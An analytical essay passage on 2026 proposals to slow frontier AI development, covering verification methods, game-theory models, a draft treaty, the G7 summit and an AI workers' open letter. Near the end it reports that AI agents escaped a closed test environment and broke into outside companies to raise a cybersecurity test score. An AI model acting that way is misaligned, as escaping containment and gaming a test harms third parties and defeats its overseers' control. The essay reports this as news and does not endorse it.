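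Anthropic had accepted a much larger cost earlier in the year over a different principle. The Defense Department wanted it to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company sued and said the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The Fudan researchers saw the dispute as part of a carefully built public image, but few companies would choose to lose that much money for their image. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose money over a stated principle, but not that it would accept a similar loss to develop AI more slowly.

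Some events that look relevant are not. Anthropic lost sales when it disabled Fable 5, but it was obeying an order. OpenAI likewise limited its preview at the government's request. OpenAI also temporarily halted some training runs that summer. This was a bigger setback because it delayed planned model releases, but it followed a security incident that any careful company would have wanted to contain.

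OpenAI's June blueprint does not fit well with the accusation that the company wants regulation to shut out competitors. A company with that aim would probably ask for licences, as Altman had in 2023, because large firms can afford to comply and small ones often cannot. The blueprint instead asked for an evaluator that could not block a release, which would burden newcomers less. That looks more like an attempt to avoid strict rules than to use them against competitors.

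Anthropic's federal framework, published on 10 June, would have let the government block or reverse model releases, including Anthropic's own, which was a real concession. Two days later, the government used a similar power on the company. The framework would also give an established lab with good contacts in Washington an advantage over a newcomer, so Sacks's suspicion is not unreasonable. But the Commerce Department's treatment of Fable 5 suggests that in June 2026 those contacts helped Anthropic less than he supposed.

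## What it would take to verify a slowdown

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which wanted any pause to be verifiable, explained in June 2026 how anyone would check that labs had slowed down. Other researchers have published fairly detailed answers since 2025. Using existing methods, inspectors could probably detect violations of an agreement at a large data centre. Small hidden sites are much harder to find, and they become more useful to a cheat every year as algorithms improve.

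### Why labs that prefer a slowdown may still race

In an example with made-up scores, two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, because the added danger cancels most of the benefit. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Both labs would rather slow down together than race together. But if its rival slows down, a lab gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Each lab therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result for countries by assuming that each one values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure.

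Now suppose that inspectors catch a lone racer with probability p, and that its rival then starts racing too, so that the cheat's score falls back to 1. The expected score from racing is

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

Slowing down earns a lab 3 points, so it is the better choice only if p is greater than one half. An added penalty of F points for getting caught lowers that threshold to 2/(4 + F). With a penalty of 4 points, inspectors need only a better than one-in-four chance of catching a lab that cheats. Inspectors who miss most violations can therefore still deter them, provided the labs believe that somebody will impose the penalty.

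This calculation assumes that each lab expects the other to slow down. Without a penalty, a lab that expects its rival to race will race too, however good the inspectors are. The calculation also ignores how long detection takes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in a model of two firms, each of which can develop AI at full speed or at an agreed fraction of it, g. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, and racing adds a risk of disaster, λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown, however short the delay. If λ is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain one, however long the delay. Between those values, the outcome depends on the delay.

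With a pace of half speed, an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.2 (again only an illustration), a slowdown cannot hold if the added risk is below about 10 per cent a year, and can hold without quick detection if the risk is above about 20 per cent. A firm that cheats for six months before anyone notices gains a lasting lead of three months' full-speed progress. In every case both firms could still end up racing, so an agreement also has to convince each side that the other will comply. Because the other side also needs time to act, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) subtracts the delay in acting from the catch-up time to find how long a lab or country has to respond.

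*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for superintelligence because winning the race could be disastrous for the winner too. If the lone racer in the example got 2 points instead of 5, each lab would want to slow down as long as it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If slowing together were also worth 4 points, any chance above one in three would be enough. Verification could then work even if it were far from perfect. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, similarly ask whether a better chance of winning is worth the added risk of catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about how good verification must be comes from disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and a government that doubts the danger will want much better verification.

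### What nuclear inspectors do

Under the IAEA's system of checks, known as safeguards, a country first declares what nuclear material it has and where. The agency keeps accounts of the material, and its inspectors visit to check them. According to a tutorial from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, inspectors take samples, confirm the physical inventory and compare a facility's design and records with what they find. They also install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with equipment between visits. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as it has on Iran and North Korea.

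Nuclear verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is extensive but not enormous. In 2014 the agency received almost a million accounting entries, and its inspectors spent about 13,000 days in the field (IAEA, 2015). The agency reports a core staff of just over 275 inspectors for 190 states.

Advanced chips, like nuclear material, are scarce, and very few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. But the IAEA does the least in the countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China. They and the three other recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards under voluntary agreements, which cover selected facilities and let them withdraw material, as Nuclear Engineering International's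 *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported. The United States and China can also veto Security Council sanctions. An AI agreement would have to bind both countries much more tightly than the IAEA does.

Knowing where the chips are is not enough, because most chips that run AI can also train it, and the owner can switch between the two without moving anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says in its *Summary* (2026) of its verification research that governments would need a way to check an operator's claim that its chips only run finished models.

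The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic had cited as a precedent, offers a different model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes its inspections. For thirteen years, each side could inspect designated sites where the other had once built the banned missiles. Inspectors could watch the perimeter and gates continuously, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not enter the factory. The inspections ended years before the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

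Inspectors could watch a data centre's gates in much the same way to check that nobody adds or removes chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rated this highly feasible within two years. Unlike a missile, however, a trained model can leave through a cable, and a prohibited training run can take place entirely indoors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world. That would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, but it would not help them find an undeclared data centre.

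Technical progress steadily weakens a fixed limit on AI training, a problem that did not arise in either nuclear precedent. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate. If the trend continues, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a fixed limit would no longer cover the models it was meant to restrict.

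The same trend helps define a slowdown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. Combined with the threefold gain from algorithms, this gives roughly a twelvefold improvement a year. If an agreement froze the size of the largest permitted training run, only the threefold gain would remain, which is a little under half the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. A fixed cap would therefore slow AI progress without stopping it, and inspectors could check compliance with the cap in the same way as with a pause.

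The estimate is rough because researchers with less compute might discover fewer algorithms, or automated AI researchers might discover many more. A limit could also be based on a property of the finished model, such as perplexity (a score of how well it predicts text), but nobody can measure that before training the model.

### The main methods and their weaknesses

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they were to use. His scale runs from methods that governments could deploy immediately, through "near-term" methods that need only engineering, to methods that still need research or are speculative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also covers methods that rely on people.

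| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | Near-term (Ansari) | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Reporting of large training runs | Deployable (Ansari) | Depends on the labs' own figures |
| On-site inspection | Deployable (Ansari) | Takes many people and exposes secrets |
| Checks built into hardware | Needs research (Ansari) | Years from wide use; owners can tamper with chips |
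| Whistleblowers | Ready to implement (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |

A register would record where each advanced chip is and who owns it. New chips would be the easiest to register because their supply chain still depends on a few companies, as it did when Altman proposed using it in 2023. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

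Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch had individually identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the chips, though it had looked only for large data centres.

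Data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One with 1,000 can use equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection threshold of 10,000 H100s rests on that single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they think a government trying to conceal a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

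A hidden site matters more if the agreement sets a low limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. A run of 10²⁷ would take the same chips about 32 years, and would take even 100,000 chips about four months. The limits in published proposals differ by the same factor of a thousand. An agreement that limited only the largest runs would be much easier to verify than one that stopped nearly all progress, at least until algorithms improved.

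A reporting rule would require labs to tell an authority about any training run above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check companies' reported figures. A lab could also evade the rule by dividing a run among several cloud providers. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which its developers could in theory have disguised as 58 runs of 10²² each. Or a lab could secretly train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stayed within the limit.

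Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to fool it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, also expresses doubt that checking only totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model, would be enough.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States and China station inspectors in each other's frontier labs. The inspectors could read, but not change, company messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, most of which labs already keep. They could also find the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for, test how much a model improves in the later stages of training, and limit how long AI agents work without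 supervision.

Inspection seems the best suited of the published methods to a slowdown, because inspectors could see the research as well as the chips. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover compute, algorithms and data, since progress in one can make up for limits on another. But inspectors would still face the problem of telling alignment work from capability work, and they could only watch labs they knew about. The commentary's claim that inspection could secure many years of delay is also rather strong for a method that no two governments have tried on AI.

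Checks built into hardware would need fewer people. A chip could count its own operations, for example, or stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they are designed to help engineers find faults and would be easy to manipulate. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. By then the supply chain may have spread to more countries, making it harder to require such chips.

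A chip's owner also has unlimited time to attack its controls. Ansari thinks a government could defeat the controls on individual chips but would find it impractical to alter thousands one by one. He is more worried about a hidden flaw introduced at the factory. He thinks chips need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting separate devices to existing data centres to record network traffic or power use. This would avoid replacing every chip, but many of these devices do not exist yet either.

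Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and any sizeable secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers who might talk. They may be least likely to talk in the countries where it would help most, because a government that hides a data centre can also punish whoever reveals it. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes among six largely independent layers of verification, along with interviews, national intelligence, chip features and two kinds of external device. In the two-lab example, three independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat, would together have a 66 per cent chance, which is enough to make slowing down the better choice even without any penalty. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also tell staff what to say in interviews.

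### A complete draft agreement

The 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains a fifteen-article draft agreement that is much stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
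| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips together with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The main limit is below the amount of computation some companies were already using to train models in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they expect algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many, and the chips would need two years to reach the prohibited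 level.

For a training run in the monitored range, a lab would have to give officials supervised access to its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. Each country would register its larger groups of chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The timetable seems too optimistic, since according to an appendix to the same paper, registration of the smallest of these groups is not expected until the second year.

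An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a technical body would run the registers, coordinate inspections and decide which AI research to restrict. Its director-general could tighten or loosen the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would partly provide the rapid response that Altman had asked for in New Delhi. The two governments would also run their own verification programmes, with access to everything the technical body learned.

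Any country could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, a protection that IAEA safeguards lack.

The Council could respond to violations by demanding more monitoring, making a country give up its chips or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets individual countries take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips, and others could still act against it afterwards.

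A serious weakness of the enforcement rules is that the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide whether to act alone. In the two-lab example, military strikes would be a very large penalty, which can make up for weak detection. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and each may doubt that the other would bomb its data centres over a training run, in which case the threat would not deter it.

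### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that governments will not agree to any of this. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree in mid-2025, but they argue that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines, exchanges of information and advance notice of large training runs, which would be useful even if the full agreement never followed. Their argument still depends on leaders coming to share a view of the risk that many experts do not hold.

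Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, which weakens the assumption that a large training run needs a large building. Ansari quotes the argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computers in general. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into distributed training and into making training more efficient. They say research bans are normally a bad idea, but think limits on chips would fail without one. That is probably right for a halt lasting decades. A slowdown of a few years could work with a narrower ban or none, because there would be less time for better algorithms to weaken the limits.

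Secrecy may be harder to overcome. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies a trade-off between transparency and security, and notes that negative claims, such as a country's claim to have no secret project, carry a heavier burden of proof. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from removing data and allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. They admit that this exception could look unfair, and it would also give a government an obvious place to hide a project.

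AI Frontiers answers the objection about trade secrets differently. It argues that states can already steal most of what labs know, through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs, so inspectors would add little to the loss. This argument is only partly convincing, because inspectors would have legal access to nearly all of a lab's secrets, while thieves take risks to get only some of them. A leading lab would also give its rivals the means to catch up, which matters less if everyone has to slow down but a great deal if the agreement collapses.

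Finally, a system that can find every large group of chips and stop it from training AI would give its controllers great power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

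Baker and colleagues would limit the danger by requiring several parties to approve any use of verification tools for enforcement. The MIRI draft does this only for the United States and China, which could each veto the other. Other members could suggest amendments, but the two governments on the Council could change the agreement for everyone without a wider vote. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets a few chip-producing states switch the chips off. He points out that the IAEA has never had the power to shut down a member's reactors remotely.

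## From the G7 summit to the July open letter

Nine days after OpenAI published the June essay, Altman proposed an international body to several of the governments that could create one, but in a milder form than he and Pachocki had described. By July he was proposing a US-led forum that would set standards and offer access to advanced AI, and the power to slow development had almost disappeared from the plan. At the end of the month, Pachocki and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies signed an open letter that revived the idea of slowing development.

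### The lunch at Évian

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) ended their summit in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains on 17 June with a working lunch on AI. France had invited more than a dozen technology executives, along with leaders from countries such as Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya. Reporters could not attend, so most accounts rely on company briefings and unnamed sources.

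An OpenAI official told Semafor that Altman was the first chief executive to speak. Altman called for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. He also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), which drew on excerpts OpenAI had released.

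Hassabis wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Axios' *New global order*. Amodei urged the leaders not to "splinter" over advanced AI. He proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. He also wanted the countries to trade chips and critical components among themselves and exclude China.

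None of the three is reported to have asked for a way to slow AI, though OpenAI and Anthropic had both published proposals for one within the previous two weeks. The governments were more immediately worried about losing access to frontier AI. Five days earlier, the US Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, and heads of state repeatedly told Altman in private meetings that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. That worry probably made them less receptive to a proposal to delay frontier AI.

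Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. The OpenAI official said Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries created the board after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks to the global financial system. It makes recommendations and relies on its members to put them into national law. China is a member of the board, so the comparison fits the forum's modest powers better than it fits a club of democracies.

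French President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that American officials saw frontier models as potentially dangerous, but he called the order against Anthropic "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He strongly urged the United States to share its best AI, and said France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation failed. President Trump called the meeting excellent. He said of AI, "We have to be very careful with it," and added that the United States was leading China, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

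The lunch produced no binding commitment. Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum in which democracies might work out safety standards, with the United States in the lead. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and was also there, said only that people had discussed several proposals and that "the consensus was we need something". The summit's nine formal declarations included one on protecting children online. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) noted that the leaders' texts did not even mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own 2023 voluntary scheme for advanced AI.

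### Altman's article in the Financial Times

Altman published a fuller version of the proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) described a body of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. As in the Évian speech, the body would set standards and provide impartial analysis. It would also make AI available to the nations and companies that took part and followed the rules. Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

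The offer of access is the most practical part of the article because it gives governments a reason to join. It would work best on countries that have no good substitute for American models. Most of those countries are not building frontier AI, however, so their compliance would do little to slow it. China has its own labs and needs access much less. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and anyone could download and modify it. A country that stayed out of the forum could therefore still get a very capable model.

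It is also unclear who would control the access. If the US government kept the power it had just used against Anthropic, a country could follow every rule and still lose the access it had joined to get. The promise would be reliable only if the forum bound the United States, and neither Altman nor the administration suggested in published remarks that it would.

| | June essay, 8 June | Évian speech, 17 June | Financial Times article, 1 July |
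|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and members | None named | No leader named; "nations" would cooperate | US-led; governments, independent experts and others |
| Standards | Not mentioned | Globally accepted standards for testing | Accepted standards |
| Analysis of capabilities and risks | Not mentioned | Expert and impartial | Expert and impartial |
| Access to AI through the body | Not mentioned | Not in the released excerpts | For participants that follow the rules |
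| Slowing development | One of the purposes of coordination | Not in the released excerpts | Implied at most, by a reference to "unsafe racing" |

The two later versions describe the body's everyday work in more detail than the June essay did, but mention slowing down less. Altman wrote in the Financial Times that the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing". This could include a slowdown, since a body that governs labs might tell them to wait. It could also mean only that every lab has to pass the same tests before it releases a model, which would stop a lab from gaining an advantage by skipping tests but leave them all free to train as fast as they liked.

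OpenAI's next account of the forum supports the narrower reading. On 15 July, Lehane quoted Altman's proposal and presented American federal legislation as its foundation. He did not mention slowing AI development, but he worried that a patchwork of state laws would delay the construction of a "global democratic AI stack".

The proposed membership had also narrowed, though less formally. In May Lehane had said China might take part. At Évian he spoke of democratic countries, and in July of a global framework built on democratic values. The Financial Times article does not exclude China, which could in theory join and follow the rules. OpenAI also used "democratic" fairly loosely. Altman thanked "the democratic nations in this room" at a lunch where, according to Semafor, he sat next to Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

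Willing countries can agree on how to test models without China and still benefit from the tests. But if only those countries slow down, Chinese labs can catch up or overtake them. Dropping China therefore made a slowdown less credible, and China's absence mattered less in a plan that no longer included one. But Altman cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as precedents, and China belongs to the main bodies behind all three.

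### Whether the standards would bind anyone

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. He said the companies would benefit from common standards even if the standards required very little of them, because different rules in every country make it harder to sell one product everywhere.

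Wheeler worried that the companies would confine the work to technical questions. The industry already writes technical standards, such as the protocols that let AI models use outside tools and AI agents communicate with each other. He also wanted standards for how companies behave, including whether they give other developers access to computing power and let auditors review their conduct. The companies would help write these under government oversight.

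Wheeler took his examples of enforcement from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that fails to meet them risks being put on a blacklist that deters banks. His other example was the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose rules on how much capital banks must hold take effect through national regulators. The committee dates from 1974, and the 2008 crisis led to its Basel III rules. Wheeler wrote that G7 leaders created the committee after the crisis, but the mistake does not affect his point about enforcement.

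A blacklist punishes countries, and Altman's condition on access could do the same if the forum withheld models from governments that ignored its rules. That would not restrain an American lab, which already has its own model. To restrain a lab, the forum would need something like the Basel arrangement, in which a national regulator can compel a company to comply. OpenAI's June blueprint for the United States proposed an evaluator that could not block a release, so under OpenAI's own plans the country leading the forum would have had no such regulator.

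Hassabis came somewhat closer on 14 July, when he proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body for the United States. It would test models before release under federal oversight, and its reviews would start as voluntary but could later become binding. The industry would fund it, which raises the same doubt about independence as when labs hire their own auditors.

Wheeler's conditions would improve the forum but would not enable it to slow AI. Most of the conduct he wanted to regulate concerns competition, and a lab could share its infrastructure fairly while training new models as fast as before. Enforcement would still be a necessary first step, because a body that cannot make a lab run a test is unlikely to be able to make it stop training.

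### American leadership and its critics

The practical case for American leadership is that most of what a forum would need to govern is in the United States. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations estimated that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The leading Western labs are also American and subject to American law. If the United States stayed out, other governments could agree on rules but would have almost no one to apply them to. Lehane said leaders from other countries at the lunch accepted that the United States could play the lead role, and Carney's reported agreement suggests this was at least partly true.

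A forum that starts with a small group can admit others later. The Financial Action Task Force began with 16 members, mostly rich Western countries, and China joined in 2007. But China wanted access to a financial system that the members dominated. An AI forum would attract China in the same way only if Chinese companies could not build comparable models themselves, and Kimi K3 suggests that they can.

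European critics of American leadership feared that Washington would shut out its own allies. Zach Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE, told the Associated Press that the order against Anthropic showed how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be without American models. Macron shared this worry, but he still wanted democracies to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes.

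China's government objected to the line itself. It presented its own plans as an alternative to an exclusive club and offered to help other countries build AI at home. This is an effective pitch to governments that have just watched Washington withdraw a model overnight. But it does less to address the problem in the June essay, because helping more countries build AI does not make frontier AI any easier to slow.

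A club of democracies could end up neglecting that problem. At Évian, for example, Gomez said the G7 should aim to produce both the most capable AI in the world and the second most capable. That is a plan for staying ahead of China, and countries following it would have little reason to slow down.

### Geneva and Shanghai

The United Nations and China offered other forums for discussing AI that July. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance. Tanner and colleagues reported that the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, or help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use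 AI. Most other groups put safety first.

That ranking is a problem for proposals to have a worldwide body slow frontier AI. Many governments have little frontier AI to slow and want more AI of every kind. They might still support a limit on the most powerful models in exchange for better access to existing ones. Countries have made roughly this exchange under the IAEA, accepting safeguards and getting access to civilian nuclear technology. Altman's forum included the offer of access but no clear limit on the most powerful models.

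The UN already had a body that could supply the impartial analysis in Altman's plan. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region of the world and Yoshua Bengio as one of its two chairs, presented its first report in Geneva. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs refused to make policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence, so somebody else would have to decide how to respond.

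The United States took part in Geneva only at the working level. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues prepared their account for a 23 July discussion among AI policy specialists and reported the participants' remarks anonymously. Several participants were fairly positive about Geneva, and some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the talks too abstract.

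China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, which would probably be based there. Specialists noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments. Some thought China had done more for other countries' AI by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

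The United States had a second grouping of its own, Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It reached 24 signatories at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Many of them wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Several specialists worried that this group and China's organisation would split AI governance into two blocs. That would be the worst arrangement for a slowdown, because the United States and China both have to agree to one and would be in different blocs.

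Neither the UN nor China offered a way to slow frontier AI, at least in the accounts of their meetings. The specialists expected little from the UN General Assembly in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. Cooperating on incident response is a much smaller task than a slowdown, but it would require the two governments to exchange some of the information that a slowdown would also require.

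### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the AI companies revived discussion of the slowdown on 28 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

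The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, although CBS News headlined its story *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

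The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cited an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, since some of the Google signatories worked in other parts of the company.

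Pachocki was listed second among the signatories. His essay with Altman had called for an organisation without explaining what it would need to work. The letter called for the tools but not the organisation, which is closer to the approach Anthropic had taken in June. It also named the US government as the one that should act first, where the essay had referred to "the world". Amodei also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman is not among the leading OpenAI signatories that thezvi listed, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

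Altman was in Washington the next day. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said he had talked to White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". He wanted governments to have the tools for slowing AI and to decide whether to use them, so that no single company would be in charge. He also told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026).

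In a podcast interview released that week, Altman said that society might need time to adapt to new levels of capability. He added that nobody should be able to mistake a slowdown for regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage, or for collusion between the labs. A Chinese report that includes that part of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), concluded that he had reversed his position since refusing to support the 2023 pause letter. His position had changed less than that, because he had objected to a pause with a fixed date and too little technical detail, and the new letter set no date and asked for the details to be worked out. He had, however, become much more willing to say publicly that a slowdown might be necessary.

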